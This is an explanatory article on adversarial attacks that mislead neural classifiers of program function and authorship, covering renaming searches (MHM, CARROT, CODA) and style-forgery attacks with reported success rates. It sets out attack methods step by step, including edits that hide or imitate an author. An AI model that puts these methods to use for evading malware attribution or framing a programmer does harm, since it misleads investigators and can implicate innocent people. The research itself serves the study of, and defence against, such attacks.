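# How Small Code Edits Mislead Neural Classifiers of Program Function and Authorship

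## What do these classifiers predict, and what counts as a slight change to a program?

Source code classification uses machine learning to label a program by analysing its text rather than running it. In functionality classification, the classifier predicts which task, from a fixed list, a program solves. In authorship attribution, it predicts which programmer, from a fixed list, wrote the code. Software engineers want functionality labels mainly for organising and searching large repositories. Investigators of malware, plagiarism and copyright disputes want authorship labels, which could also identify programmers who wish to stay anonymous.

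A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit that changes a program's text but not its behaviour, such as renaming a variable or turning a for loop into a while loop. Since about 2019, researchers have shown that classifiers of both kinds often change their output after such an edit.

### The two standard datasets

Much of the work on functionality uses the OJ dataset, which Mou, Li and colleagues (2014) collected in *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*. The programs come from an online judge, a website that runs students' solutions to programming exercises and marks them right or wrong. They took 500 programs for each of 104 problems, 52,000 in all, and used the problem number as the label, so two programs have "the same functionality" if they solve the same exercise. The programs average 36 lines. Random guessing would be right about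 1% of the time. A linear classifier given only counts of code elements reached 52.0% accuracy, and their tree-based network reached 94.0%.

Later users of the dataset often clean it first. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, discarded files that a C++ parser rejected, removed comments and lines such as `#include`, and replaced every string and number with a placeholder. This left 48,642 files. The remaining clues in them are mostly the structure of the code and its identifiers (the names programmers choose for variables and functions).

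Authorship datasets usually come from Google Code Jam (GCJ), an international programming contest that Google ran over several rounds a year. GCJ datasets differ in language and number of authors. The most important one here comes from *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019). It holds 1,632 C++ files by 204 authors, each of whom solved the same eight problems. Quiring and colleagues trained their classifiers on seven problems and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested on every problem. Because every author solved every problem, a classifier cannot do well just by recognising the problem.

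Each GCJ file has two true labels, the problem it solves and its author, and a researcher could train a classifier on either. The OJ dataset records only the problem.

Both datasets are tidier than ordinary software. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, define attribution so that the answer may also be "someone else", but most experiments drop that option. Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, surveyed 47 studies and found that they focused mainly on closed-world attribution, where the true author is always on the list, and relied heavily on a few benchmarks. This reliance matters because accuracy can depend greatly on the set-up. A model that Bogomolov and colleagues built told 40 authors apart with 98% accuracy in one set-up, but its accuracy was 22% for 21 developers in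 a more realistic one. Authorship verification, which has been studied less, means deciding whether two pieces of code have the same author, who may be unknown to the model.

### How a program becomes model input

The following C++ program reads a number n and prints the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Given 4, it prints 10.

```cpp
#include <stdio.h>
#include <iostream>

int main() {
    int n, sum = 0;
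    scanf("%d", &n);
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        sum += i;
    }
    printf("%d\n", sum);
    return 0;
}
```

The simplest way to prepare source code for a model is to split it into tokens, the smallest units of the language. The line `sum += i;` has four tokens: `sum`, `+=`, `i` and the semicolon. A model can take the tokens in order or just count how often each one appears.

An alternative is to parse the program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents its grammatical structure. In the tree for this program, the addition is a node below the loop node, with `sum` and `i` as its leaves. The tree omits indentation and most punctuation but normally keeps identifiers.

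Authorship researchers have also designed features by hand to capture coding style, meaning how a programmer tends to write code when there are several ways to produce the same behaviour. Quiring and colleagues sort these features into layout (such as indentation width), lexical (such as how often the word `int` occurs) and syntactic (such as how often one kind of AST node sits directly above another). They excluded layout features from their experiments because any formatting tool can erase them.

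### The models

The experiments repeatedly use five kinds of model. The simplest one for classifying functionality is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes tokens one at a time and carries an internal state from each token to the next. For their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM that classified 92.9% of OJ test programs correctly.

*A Novel Neural Source Code Representation based on Abstract Syntax Tree* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ASTNN, which splits a program's AST into one small tree per statement, so that a loop's header and each statement in its body become separate trees. ASTNN converts each small tree into a vector (a list of numbers), combining the nodes from the leaves upward. A recurrent network runs over these vectors in both directions, and the result goes to a final classification layer. ASTNN reached 98.2% on OJ. Splitting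 by statement helped a little, since the same design reached 96.2% on unsplit trees.

For authorship, Bogomolov and colleagues built PbNN, short for path-based neural network. It represents a program as a collection of path-contexts. Each consists of two leaves of the AST and the route through the tree that joins them. One path-context from the program above would be roughly

(`sum`, name ↑ addition-assignment ↓ name, `i`)

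where the arrows mark the climb from the first leaf and the descent to the second. The network turns the collection into a single vector and outputs a probability for each candidate author. It has a great many parameters, since it must learn a vector for every distinct token and path, and so it needs many samples per author. On the GCJ set of 204 authors its accuracy was 84.8%, according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *RoPGen*.

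DL-CAIS is a hybrid, and its input contains no tree at all. Abuhamad, AbuHmed and colleagues, in *Large-Scale and Language-Oblivious Code Authorship Identification*, start from single words and runs of two or three words, and give each such term *t* in a file *d* the weight

TF(*t*, *d*) × (log(|D| / DF(*t*)) + 1)

where TF is the term's frequency in the file, |D| is the number of files and DF(*t*) is the number of files that contain the term. A term gets a high weight if it is common in this file and rare elsewhere. The weights pass through three recurrent layers and three fully connected ones. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, then picks the author. The forest is there because the network alone was right only 86.2% of the time with 1,000 programmers. Li and colleagues measured 88.2% for DL-CAIS on the 204 GCJ authors.

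Pretrained code models are the newest of the five. Each is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, first trained on a large body of code. CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters, was trained partly to fill in hidden tokens. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) adapted seven such models to authorship attribution by adding a classification layer and training them further on files with known authors. CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, fewer than most of the files contain, so they cut long files into chunks, added up each author's scores across them and chose the author with the highest total.

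### Three edits to the program

Three possible edits to the program are renaming `sum` to `ans`, replacing the for loop with a while loop, and printing with `cout`, the C++ output stream, instead of `printf`, the older C function.

```cpp
#include <stdio.h>
#include <iostream>

int main() {
    int n, ans = 0;
    scanf("%d", &n);
    int i = 1;
    while (i <= n) {
        ans += i;
        i++;
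    }
    std::cout << ans << "\n";
    return 0;
}
```

Given 4, the program still prints 10. The edits differ in what they change:

| Edit | Text | Tokens | AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum` to `ans` | One word changes in three places | Three tokens change; their number and order do not | Same shape, new names on three leaves |
| `for` to `while` | The loop header spreads over three lines | `for` becomes `while`; the other tokens are the same ones in a new order | A loop node with four parts becomes a declaration and a loop node with two; the increment moves into the body |
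| `printf` to `cout` | One line changes | Seven tokens become eight | A function call becomes two nested `<<` operations |

How much these edits affect a classifier depends on its input. Mou and colleagues' network distinguishes only 44 kinds of tree node and treats all identifiers as one kind, so the renaming does not change its input. In PbNN, the renaming changes only the ends of some path-contexts, while the new loop changes the routes. In a model that only counts tokens, the new loop would appear as one keyword swapped for another. Word choice matters a good deal in DL-CAIS. Abuhamad and colleagues plotted the weights of thirty terms, including `ans` and `cout`, for five contest programmers, and the weights differed between programmers. `cout` is an ordinary command, but it was distinctive because few contestants used it.

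Li and colleagues catalogued 23 style attributes in C, C++ and Java. These describe single tokens (how a programmer forms names), statements (which library functions print the output), blocks (whether a loop uses for or while) and whole functions (how deeply the code nests). Some attributes, such as loop type, have only a few possible values, while others, such as variable names, have practically no limit and so give an attacker far more to try.

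Researchers define a "slight" change differently. In their attack, Quiring and colleagues required edited code to produce the same output as the original and to look plausible to another developer, which ruled out junk code and odd syntax. When Li and colleagues re-ran that attack, they also capped the number of transformations, allowing at most three per program when imitating a particular author. This cap does not limit how much text changes, because one transformation may rename a variable in fifty places.

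### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier that was right about it becomes wrong, while the correct label stays the same. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives a formal version for code. Let *f* be the classifier and *x* a program with correct label *y*, where *f*(*x*) = *y*. A program *x′* is an adversarial example for *x* if

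- *x′* obeys all the rules of the programming language,
- *x′* and *x* produce the same output on every legal input, and
- *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*.

In one example, renaming a variable from `a` to `argc` is enough to mislead the classifier. For authorship, researchers also adopt the convention that the original programmer remains the correct label, even though software made the edits.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, which in authorship attribution hides the real author. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives one chosen wrong label, which in authorship attribution means imitating a particular person. Quiring and colleagues consider targeted attacks more serious because a malware developer could use one to frame an innocent person.

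Most of the attacks assume black-box access, meaning the attacker can query the model and see its outputs, but not its parameters or training data. In Quiring and colleagues' study, the attacker receives a score for every candidate author and can therefore tell whether an edit has moved the classifier closer to a mistake. Li and colleagues assume a harder setting, in which a query returns only the predicted author.

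The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs for which the attack reaches its goal, so it depends on which programs count as attacked. Li and colleagues divide by the correctly classified test programs when the attack is untargeted and by all test programs when it is targeted. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 programs and an untargeted attack changes its output on 40 of those 80. The success rate is 50% if we divide by the 80 correctly classified programs and 40% if we divide by all 100.

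Clean accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered programs, 80% in this example. Robust accuracy is the share of programs it classifies correctly under every edit the attacker is allowed. Nobody can try every edit, so researchers estimate robust accuracy with particular attacks. Here the classifier still gets 40 programs right after the attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. A better attack might lower this estimate.

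### Why code is harder to perturb than images

Adversarial examples became familiar through image classifiers, where an attacker can compute which direction of change most increases the classifier's error and can shift every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Neither step carries over directly to code, because program text is discrete and has nothing halfway between `for` and `while`.

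Careless edits also break programs. If someone renames `sum` in the declaration above but forgets the line inside the loop, the program does not compile. Renaming `i` to `n` throughout the for loop is worse, because the program still compiles but the loop condition becomes `n <= n`, which is always true. Zhang and colleagues measured the problem in 2020 by taking an attack designed for English sentences, which swaps words for similar ones, and applying it to OJ programs. It changed the LSTM's output for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of those altered programs were still valid code, so the real success rate was 10.3%.

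Attackers also face what Quiring and colleagues call the problem-feature space dilemma. The classifier works on numerical features, but the attacker has to edit text. Moving one declaration a few lines down changes several features at once, by amounts that are hard to predict. An attacker who instead calculates the ideal feature values may find that no valid program has them. Attackers therefore usually prepare a set of edits that should be safe, apply them in various combinations and query the classifier to see which combinations mislead it.

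These edits affect the two tasks differently. After all three changes, the program above still adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and anyone can check its output to confirm that the correct functionality label is the same. A classifier that now predicts a different label has relied on something that does not determine what the program does. The true author is also the same, but no test of the output can confirm who that is, and the edits changed some of the evidence, namely the name `sum`, the for loop and the call to `printf`. In experiments, such edits cause both kinds of classifier to make mistakes.

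## How can small edits change a program's predicted function?

An attacker who wants a functionality classifier to mislabel a program can choose from many edits. A program with five variables and 5,000 possible names for each has more than a quintillion renamed versions, all with the same behaviour. Nobody can try them all, so attack methods differ mainly in how they search.

Most of these attacks begin by renaming variables. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) explains that renaming is practical because a variable usually appears in several places, so one renaming changes the input in all of them, and because the edited program still compiles.

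### A random search through names

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM), a renaming attack, in 2020, and later studies still use it as a baseline. It starts from a program *x* that the classifier correctly labels as *y* and repeats three steps.

1. **Pick an identifier.** The attack lists the variables and functions that the program itself defines and picks one at random.
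2. **Propose a new name.** It draws a name at random from a list of identifiers in the model's vocabulary, leaving out any that the program already defines. Replacing every occurrence of the old name gives a new program, *x′*.
3. **Accept or reject.** Let *C*(*x*)[*y*] be the classifier's confidence in the true label, a number between 0 and 1. The attack keeps the new name with probability

min(1, (1 − *C*(*x′*)[*y*]) / (1 − *C*(*x*)[*y*]))

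Whenever the attack accepts a renaming, it checks whether the predicted label has changed. If so, it has found an adversarial example. Otherwise, it continues from the latest version of the program until it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

The restriction in step 2 prevents renames such as `i` to `n`, which would merge two variables and break the loop. Any other name is allowed. The attack doesn't favor names similar to the original, so `count` is no more likely to become `cnt` than to become `argc`.

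Here is how three rounds might go for the program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The confidence values are invented.

| Proposed renaming | Confidence in the true label | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum` to `total` | falls from 0.95 to 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 | Accepted, since the ratio is above 1 |
| `n` to `len` | rises from 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 | Accepted half the time; suppose it is rejected |
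| `i` to `argc` | falls from 0.80 to 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.20 = 3 | Accepted |

After the third round, the attack has succeeded if any other label has a confidence above 0.40. This is possible but not certain, because the other 103 labels share the remaining 0.60.

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a distribution when only relative probabilities are easy to compute. In MHM the distribution covers all the valid renamed versions of a program, and each version has a weight π proportional to 1 − *C*(*x*)[*y*]. Versions that the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, therefore carry the most weight. The general formula for the acceptance probability is

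min(1, π(*x′*) *Q*(*x* | *x′*) / (π(*x*) *Q*(*x′* | *x*)))

where *Q*(*x′* | *x*) is the probability of proposing *x′* from *x*. MHM picks both the identifier and the new name uniformly at random, so it is about as likely to propose changing `total` back to `sum` as it was to propose the original change. The *Q* terms then cancel, leaving the simpler ratio in step 3.

The attack sometimes accepts a renaming that makes the classifier more confident in the right answer, because a search that takes only improvements can get stuck at a version where no single renaming helps, even though two together would. For a rise of the same size, it accepts the change less often when confidence is already high. If confidence rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the ratio is 0.01/0.02 and the attack accepts the change half the time. If it rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the ratio is 0.59/0.60 and the attack accepts it about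 98% of the time. The search therefore tends to keep its early gains and explores more freely once the classifier's confidence has dropped.

MHM needs only black-box access, but the classifier must return its confidence in the true label and not just the label it has chosen.

### How often the search succeeds

Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM and an ASTNN on 38,924 of the cleaned OJ programs and kept 9,718 for testing. For each model, they then attacked 1,000 of the test programs it had classified correctly.

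| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Implied robust accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 92.9% | 71.3% | 26.7% |
| ASTNN | 98.2% | 92.1% | 7.8% |

The last column is the clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. This calculation assumes that the 1,000 programs are representative of all the programs the model classified correctly.

Every program that MHM altered was valid: when Zhang and colleagues put back the strings, numbers and macros they had stripped out, the programs compiled and gave the same outputs as the originals on the test cases. The word-swapping attack borrowed from natural language produced mostly invalid programs, and filtering its proposals with a language model trained on code raised the valid share only from 9.7% to 11.1%. That attack could not run against ASTNN, because ASTNN has to parse a program before classifying it. It also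 took several days, while MHM took several hours.

ASTNN was more accurate than the LSTM but easier to mislead. Although renaming doesn't change the shape of the syntax trees ASTNN works on, the leaves of those trees still carry names. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why ASTNN did worse than the LSTM. Its larger vocabulary (8,878 entries against 5,000) may have contributed by allowing it to distinguish more names, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

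### Why a name can outweigh the code

In one successful attack, the program dealt with prime numbers and contained the identifier `sushu`, which is "prime number" in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. MHM renamed it to `maxindex`, and the classifier switched to a wrong label.

The name `sushu` is a sensible clue because, among unaltered student programs, it is strongly associated with problems about primes. A person skimming the code would use it too. But a program can test for primes without using the name, and a program that does something else could contain it. Zhang and colleagues call such a cue a non-robust feature, meaning one that helps predict the label in the data but that an attacker can change freely. They took the idea from work on image classifiers by Ilyas and others (2019).

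The definition is simplest for two classes, where the label *y* is +1 or −1. A feature *f* turns each program *x* into a number *f*(*x*). It is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over the data is positive, so *f*(*x*) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker, using only allowed edits, changes every program to make *y* · *f*(*x*) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

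Suppose half the programs in a dataset are about primes (*y* = +1) and half are not (*y* = −1). Let *f* be +1 if a program contains the name `sushu` and −1 if it does not. Say that 30% of the prime programs use the name and none of the others do. Then *y* · *f* is +1 for all of the other programs and for 30% of the prime ones, and the average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.3

so the feature is useful. Now let an attacker rename variables. She removes `sushu` from every prime program that has it and gives the name to some variable in each of the others. The product becomes −1 for every program, and so does the average.

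Whether a feature is robust depends on which edits the rules allow. Renaming cannot affect a feature such as "has a division inside a for loop", but rewriting the loop as a while loop can.

The `sushu` case is a single illustration of how names might explain the errors, and Zhang and colleagues say only that identifiers "may be" non-robust features. MHM succeeded less often against models they had retrained with renamed programs in the training set, which gives their explanation some support. A later paper, *A Causal Learning Framework for Enhancing Robustness of Source Code Models*, takes up a similar idea by distinguishing causal features of code from spurious ones, and its test tasks include functionality classification.

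Removing comments, strings and numbers from the data may also have made names matter more than usual. A student's comment might well have stated the task, and a printed message or an unusual constant might have revealed it. A classifier given those clues might rely less on names, but it might instead rely on comments, which are even easier to change.

A classifier can reach good accuracy on OJ without using identifier names. The tree-based network of Mou and colleagues classified 94.0% of programs correctly while ignoring those names, so renaming a variable cannot change the network's output. ASTNN was about four percentage points more accurate, for several reasons besides its use of names, but renaming alone misled it on most of the programs it had classified correctly.

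### Adding code that never runs

Renaming is only one kind of harmless edit. Several members of the same group went further in a larger study. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models*, presented CARROT, a set of tools for attacking code classifiers, estimating their robustness and retraining them. Its attacks can rename variables, functions and user-defined types. They can also insert or delete three kinds of statement that do nothing: empty statements, branches whose condition is never true, and loops whose condition is false from the start. In the summing program, such insertions might look like this:

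```cpp
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        sum += i;
        if (false);
    }
    while (false);
    printf("%d\n", sum);
```

The output is the same as before, but the syntax tree now has an extra branch and an extra loop.

CARROT's renaming attack also searches differently from MHM. A neural network represents each name as a vector, known as its embedding, and calculus gives the direction in which a small movement of that vector would increase the network's error fastest. This direction is the gradient. Moving a little way along it usually leads to a point that corresponds to no name at all, so CARROT uses the gradient to rank the names that do exist. If *s* is the current name, *t* a possible replacement, *e*(·) the embedding and *L* the classifier's error on the true label, the score of *t* is

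(*e*(*t*) − *e*(*s*)) / ‖*e*(*t*) − *e*(*s*)‖ · ∂*L*/∂*e*(*s*)

The first factor is the direction from the old name to the new one, scaled to length 1, and the dot denotes its dot product with the gradient. In two dimensions, with a gradient of (1, 0), a name that lies (3, 1) away from the current one scores 0.95 and a name that lies (1, 3) away scores 0.32, so the attack chooses the former.

The attack queries the classifier with each of the top-ranked names and keeps the one that lowers confidence in the true label the most. If none lowers it, the attack leaves the program unchanged for that round. This strategy is called hill climbing. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's parameters, so the renaming attack is no longer black-box. CARROT has no gradient to use for inserted statements, so it tries random insertions and deletions instead. The more statements it has already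 added, the less likely it is to add another.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks: functionality classification on OJ, clone detection (deciding whether two programs do the same thing) and defect prediction. In each of five runs, they attacked a random fifth of the test programs. As a baseline, they ran a much cruder search that tries one random edit at a time and keeps it only if confidence in the true label falls. Even this search made the models much less accurate. The table covers the six models they trained for functionality classification.

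| Model | Clean accuracy on OJ | Average loss from random renaming | Average loss from random do-nothing statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 93.8% | 66.1% | 40.7% |
| LSTM | 95.6% | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| ASTNN | 98.0% | 45.7% | 29.9% |
| LSCNN | 94.9% | 51.9% | 45.1% |
| TBCNN | 90.6% | 65.2% | 12.5% |
| CodeBERT | 96.9% | 61.6% | 25.1% |

GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, LSCNN processes code statement by statement, and TBCNN is the network of Mou and colleagues. The losses are relative, so a drop from 90% to 45% is a 50% loss. They are averaged over the three tasks, except for CodeBERT, where they are averaged over functionality and defect prediction.

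TBCNN's 65.2% loss from renaming was measured on a version that Zhang, Fu and colleagues wrote themselves. The original network ignored identifiers, but for convenience they used ASTNN's way of representing nodes, which includes the names on the leaves. This made their version sensitive to renaming. It was also less accurate on OJ than the original (90.6% against 94.0%), though other differences between the two versions may account for that. The comparison still shows how much the effect of renaming depends on a single choice about the input.

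The full CARROT attacks did much more damage than the random ones. For the GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, gradient-guided renaming removed 93.2% of performance on average across the three tasks, and inserting and deleting statements removed 78.8%. For functionality alone, estimated robustness on OJ was below 2% for each of the three models, and 1.4% for the LSTM. A program counts as robust in this estimate only if both the renaming and statement attacks fail. These estimates are lower than those implied by the 2020 results. The models were not identical, but a large part of the difference probably comes from the better search and the wider choice of edits.

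The guided search also needed fewer queries, averaging 123 to find an adversarial example for ASTNN on OJ, about a tenth of what MHM needed. But on clone detection, MHM did far better than CARROT against ASTNN and TBCNN. Zhang, Fu and colleagues found in the logs that the hill climbing had often got stuck at points where no single edit helped. MHM can escape these points because it sometimes accepts a bad edit.

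Removing do-nothing statements before a program reaches the classifier would block attacks that rely on them. Compilers can already do this, and GCC, a widely used one, has an option for it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues point out that most code models do not include this step.

### Imitating programs with a different label

Pretraining might make CodeBERT and similar models less dependent on the quirks of one dataset. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, tested several pretrained models on five tasks, including functionality and authorship classification. On unedited programs from OJ, accuracy was 98.18% for CodeBERT and 98.66% for GraphCodeBERT, a related model also pretrained on how data flows between variables.

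Their attack, CODA, edits a program so that it resembles programs with a different label. It first finds the label that the classifier ranks second most likely, on the assumption that this is the easiest mistake to cause. It then samples 256 training programs that have this label and that the classifier labels correctly. Finally, it hides all identifiers and keeps, as references, the 64 programs most similar to the one under attack.

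CODA first changes the target's structure using 20 rewriting rules, which convert between for and while loops, rearrange if-else branches, expand or contract arithmetic shorthand such as `+=`, and replace constants with variables that hold the same value. It applies each rule at a rate that matches the references. If the references contain 30 while loops and 10 for loops, each for loop in the target becomes a while loop with probability 30/40. CODA produces 64 variants this way and keeps the one closest to the references.

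Next it renames identifiers, using only names that occur in the references and starting with the replacements closest in meaning to the original names. After each renaming it queries the classifier and stops if the label has changed. If the second most likely label for the summing program were "compute a factorial", the program would gradually take on the loops and variable names of students' factorial programs, while still computing a sum.

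Tian, Chen and Jin compared CODA with CARROT and with ALERT, a 2022 renaming attack designed to choose natural-looking names. The figures below are shares of the correctly classified OJ test programs, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | Success against CodeBERT | Success against GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 10.04% | 11.22% |
| CARROT | 44.15% | 42.76% |
| CODA | 56.74% | 57.44% |

CodeBERT's estimated robust accuracy is about 88% when tested with ALERT but about 42% with CODA on the same test set. A low attack success rate may therefore only mean that the attack was weak or tightly restricted, and it is hard to compare models across studies that used different attacks.

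With that caution, pretraining seems to have helped somewhat. Even CODA's success rates are below the 71.3% and 92.1% that MHM achieved against the LSTM and ASTNN in 2020. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also estimated that CodeBERT was more robust than LSCNN and TBCNN, and suggested its size and pretraining as reasons. But although CodeBERT had classified about 98% of the test set correctly, it failed on more than half of those programs after the edits.

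Longer programs were slightly easier to attack. Across the five datasets, the correlation between a program's length and CODA's success was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports that many attacks succeeded after replacing just one identifier. It also found that the identifier's position matters. In clone detection, for example, attacks were more likely to succeed when they replaced names inside `for`, `if` and `try` statements.

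### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements for functionality classification are scarce. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, which mainly tests a defence, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) report an attack success rate of 32.10% on OJ without the defence. They do not say which model or attack produced that number, so it cannot show whether classifiers have become more robust since 2023.

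Newer attacks tend to be tested on other tasks. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) introduces Strike, which changes a program's structure, then replaces identifiers with similar ones. Its main results cover clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation. Published attack results are also hard to find for CodeNet, a collection of online-judge programs that is much larger than OJ and would suit such experiments.

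Han and colleagues did attack two larger language models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, but on defect detection, where the answer is yes or no. The ALERT attack succeeded 86.54% of the time against StarCoder and 68.74% against CodeLlama, compared with 46.80% against the much smaller CodeBERT. These results don't establish that larger models are more fragile, because StarCoder's accuracy on unedited code was 50.14% and CodeLlama's was 48.16%, roughly the same as random guessing. An attacker can change the answer of a model that is close to guessing without finding a special weakness.

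Other recent studies apply harmless edits to tasks that require some grasp of what a program does. They agree that such edits still cause errors, but they disagree about which edits matter most:

- **Predicting a program's output.** *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, fell from 99.24% accuracy to about 76.40% when the variables had new names. It fell by about the same amount under other behaviour-preserving changes. For most of the models in the study, renaming made only a small difference.
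- **Code understanding.** In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), renaming variables slightly improved the results of two open models, CodeGemma and GraniteCode. Loop unrolling, which writes out the repetitions of a loop one after another, cut CodeGemma's accuracy from 30.9% to 8.9% and GraniteCode's from 32.6% to 8.1%.
- **Repairing faulty programs.** *HEJ-Robust* (2026) tested eight kinds of edit on models trained to fix bugs. Renaming local variables was the most harmful, reducing performance by 50.5% to 57.31%, while exchanging one kind of loop for another had a moderate effect. The larger models often lost more than the smaller ones.

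Part of the disagreement may come from how much each model had learned to use names. The repair models were trained specifically for repair, and *HEJ-Robust* suggests that they learned to depend on identifier patterns in their training data. CodeGemma and GraniteCode were already wrong about two thirds of the time on the original programs, so their results are weak evidence about stronger models.

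None of these three tasks involves choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the figures don't show how the models would perform on OJ. These studies also apply a given type of edit to every program and count the errors, whereas MHM, CARROT and CODA query the model repeatedly until they find a version that it gets wrong. GPT-5.2 lost about 23 percentage points without any such search, and an attacker who could query the model many times for each program would probably find more errors.

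## How do small style edits make a classifier name the wrong programmer?

The kinds of edit that mislead functionality classifiers also mislead authorship classifiers, and people can choose them without a search algorithm. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, asked 28 programmers to edit a program by one Google Code Jam contestant to look like the work of another. The participants had no training in forgery and did not know which features the classifier used.

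The classifier was a random forest that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues published in 2015, and several later attacks also target it. It uses layout, lexical and syntactic features. Simko and colleagues trained it on groups of 5, 20 and 50 programmers. On unaltered code, it made no mistakes with the group of 5 and had a precision of 82.3% with the group of 50.

Each participant compared two authors' solutions to the same problems, then edited a program by one author to imitate the other. Afterwards, they could test the result on the classifiers and keep editing. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the three groups.

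| Result | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier names the chosen victim | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Classifier names anyone but the original author | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The most common edits were simple. Among the participants, 25 renamed variables, 23 copied whole lines from the victim's other programs and 22 changed which libraries the program included. Very few changed the algorithm. Simple edits had a large effect because 55.0% of the features in the five-author classifier involved a variable name, a library call, a macro or a literal value. On average, only 23.5% of the features in a forgery had the same value as in the original program.

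Simko and colleagues also showed the forgeries to 21 other programmers who had studied the victim's code. The forgeries fooled them 56.6% of the time at first, but only 23.7% of the time once they knew that some of the programs might be forged. The warning also made them suspicious of genuine code, and their accuracy on it fell from 92.7% to 76.2%.

### Thirty-six ways to rewrite a program

In 2019, two groups published tools for this kind of forgery. In *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects*, Matyukhina, Stakhanova and colleagues imitated developers on GitHub and reported that their edits reduced the likelihood of identifying an author to 0% while keeping the code readable. Quiring and colleagues published their attack a few months later, and other researchers have often reused it or compared their own attacks with it.

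The attack edits C++ programs with 36 transformers, which fall into five families. Each transformer finds a place where its edit is possible, makes the edit and adjusts the rest of the file to match.

| Family | Transformers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 5 | Turn a for loop into a while loop; move a block of code into a new function |
| Declaration | 14 | Change `int` to `long`; replace a C++ string with an array of characters |
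| API | 9 | Print with `printf` instead of `cout`; read input from a file instead of the keyboard |
| Template | 4 | Rename variables; add included libraries or type names that the victim tends to use |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | Add or remove optional braces; add `return 0` at the end of the program |

Some of these edits take a fair amount of analysis. To replace `cout` with `printf`, for example, the transformer has to work out the type of every printed value and trace back through the program to find how many decimal places `cout` was set to show.

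The template transformers work best when the attacker has code written by the victim. They can take the victim's favorite variable names, constants and type names from two files. Without such files, they try names and libraries that were common in the previous year's contest.

### Searching for the right sequence

Because of the problem-feature space dilemma, an attacker cannot calculate ideal feature values and then write code to match. Those values might require two kinds of AST node to be adjacent where the C++ grammar forbids it, and even when a suitable program exists, there is no general way to construct it. The attacker therefore edits the code, submits it to the classifier and checks the scores.

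With up to 36 choices at every step, there are about 60 million possible sequences of five edits. Hill climbing tends to fail because a single edit often leaves the score unchanged. Quiring and colleagues instead look several edits ahead, using a form of Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

In the search tree, each node is a version of the program and each branch is an edit. Suppose Alice wrote the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and the attacker wants the classifier to name Bob. The classifier gives Bob a score of 0.05 for the original program. One round of the search might go as follows, with invented scores.

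1. **Selection.** The attack picks a version to explore from. At the start, the tree contains only the original program, so it picks that.
2. **Simulation and expansion.** It generates random sequences of up to five edits, applies them and asks the classifier for Bob's score at the end of each sequence. Changing the for loop to a while loop and then `printf` to `cout` gives 0.30. Changing the loop and then renaming `sum` to `ans` gives 0.15. Renaming `sum` alone gives 0.06. The attack adds these versions to the tree. Two of the sequences start with the loop edit, so they share a node.
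3. **Backpropagation.** It records each score at the end of its sequence and at every node on the way back to the root, and it adds one to the visit count of each of those nodes.

The tree then holds this information:

| Version of the program | Visits | Scores recorded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.06 | 0.17 |
| While loop | 2 | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.225 |
| While loop and `cout` | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
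| While loop and `ans` | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| `ans` only | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In later rounds, selection starts at the root and moves down the tree. The rule for choosing a branch alternates between the highest average score, the fewest visits and the most varied scores. Here the highest average leads to the while-loop version, and the fewest visits to the version with only `ans`. The search therefore spends time on promising edits while still trying the others.

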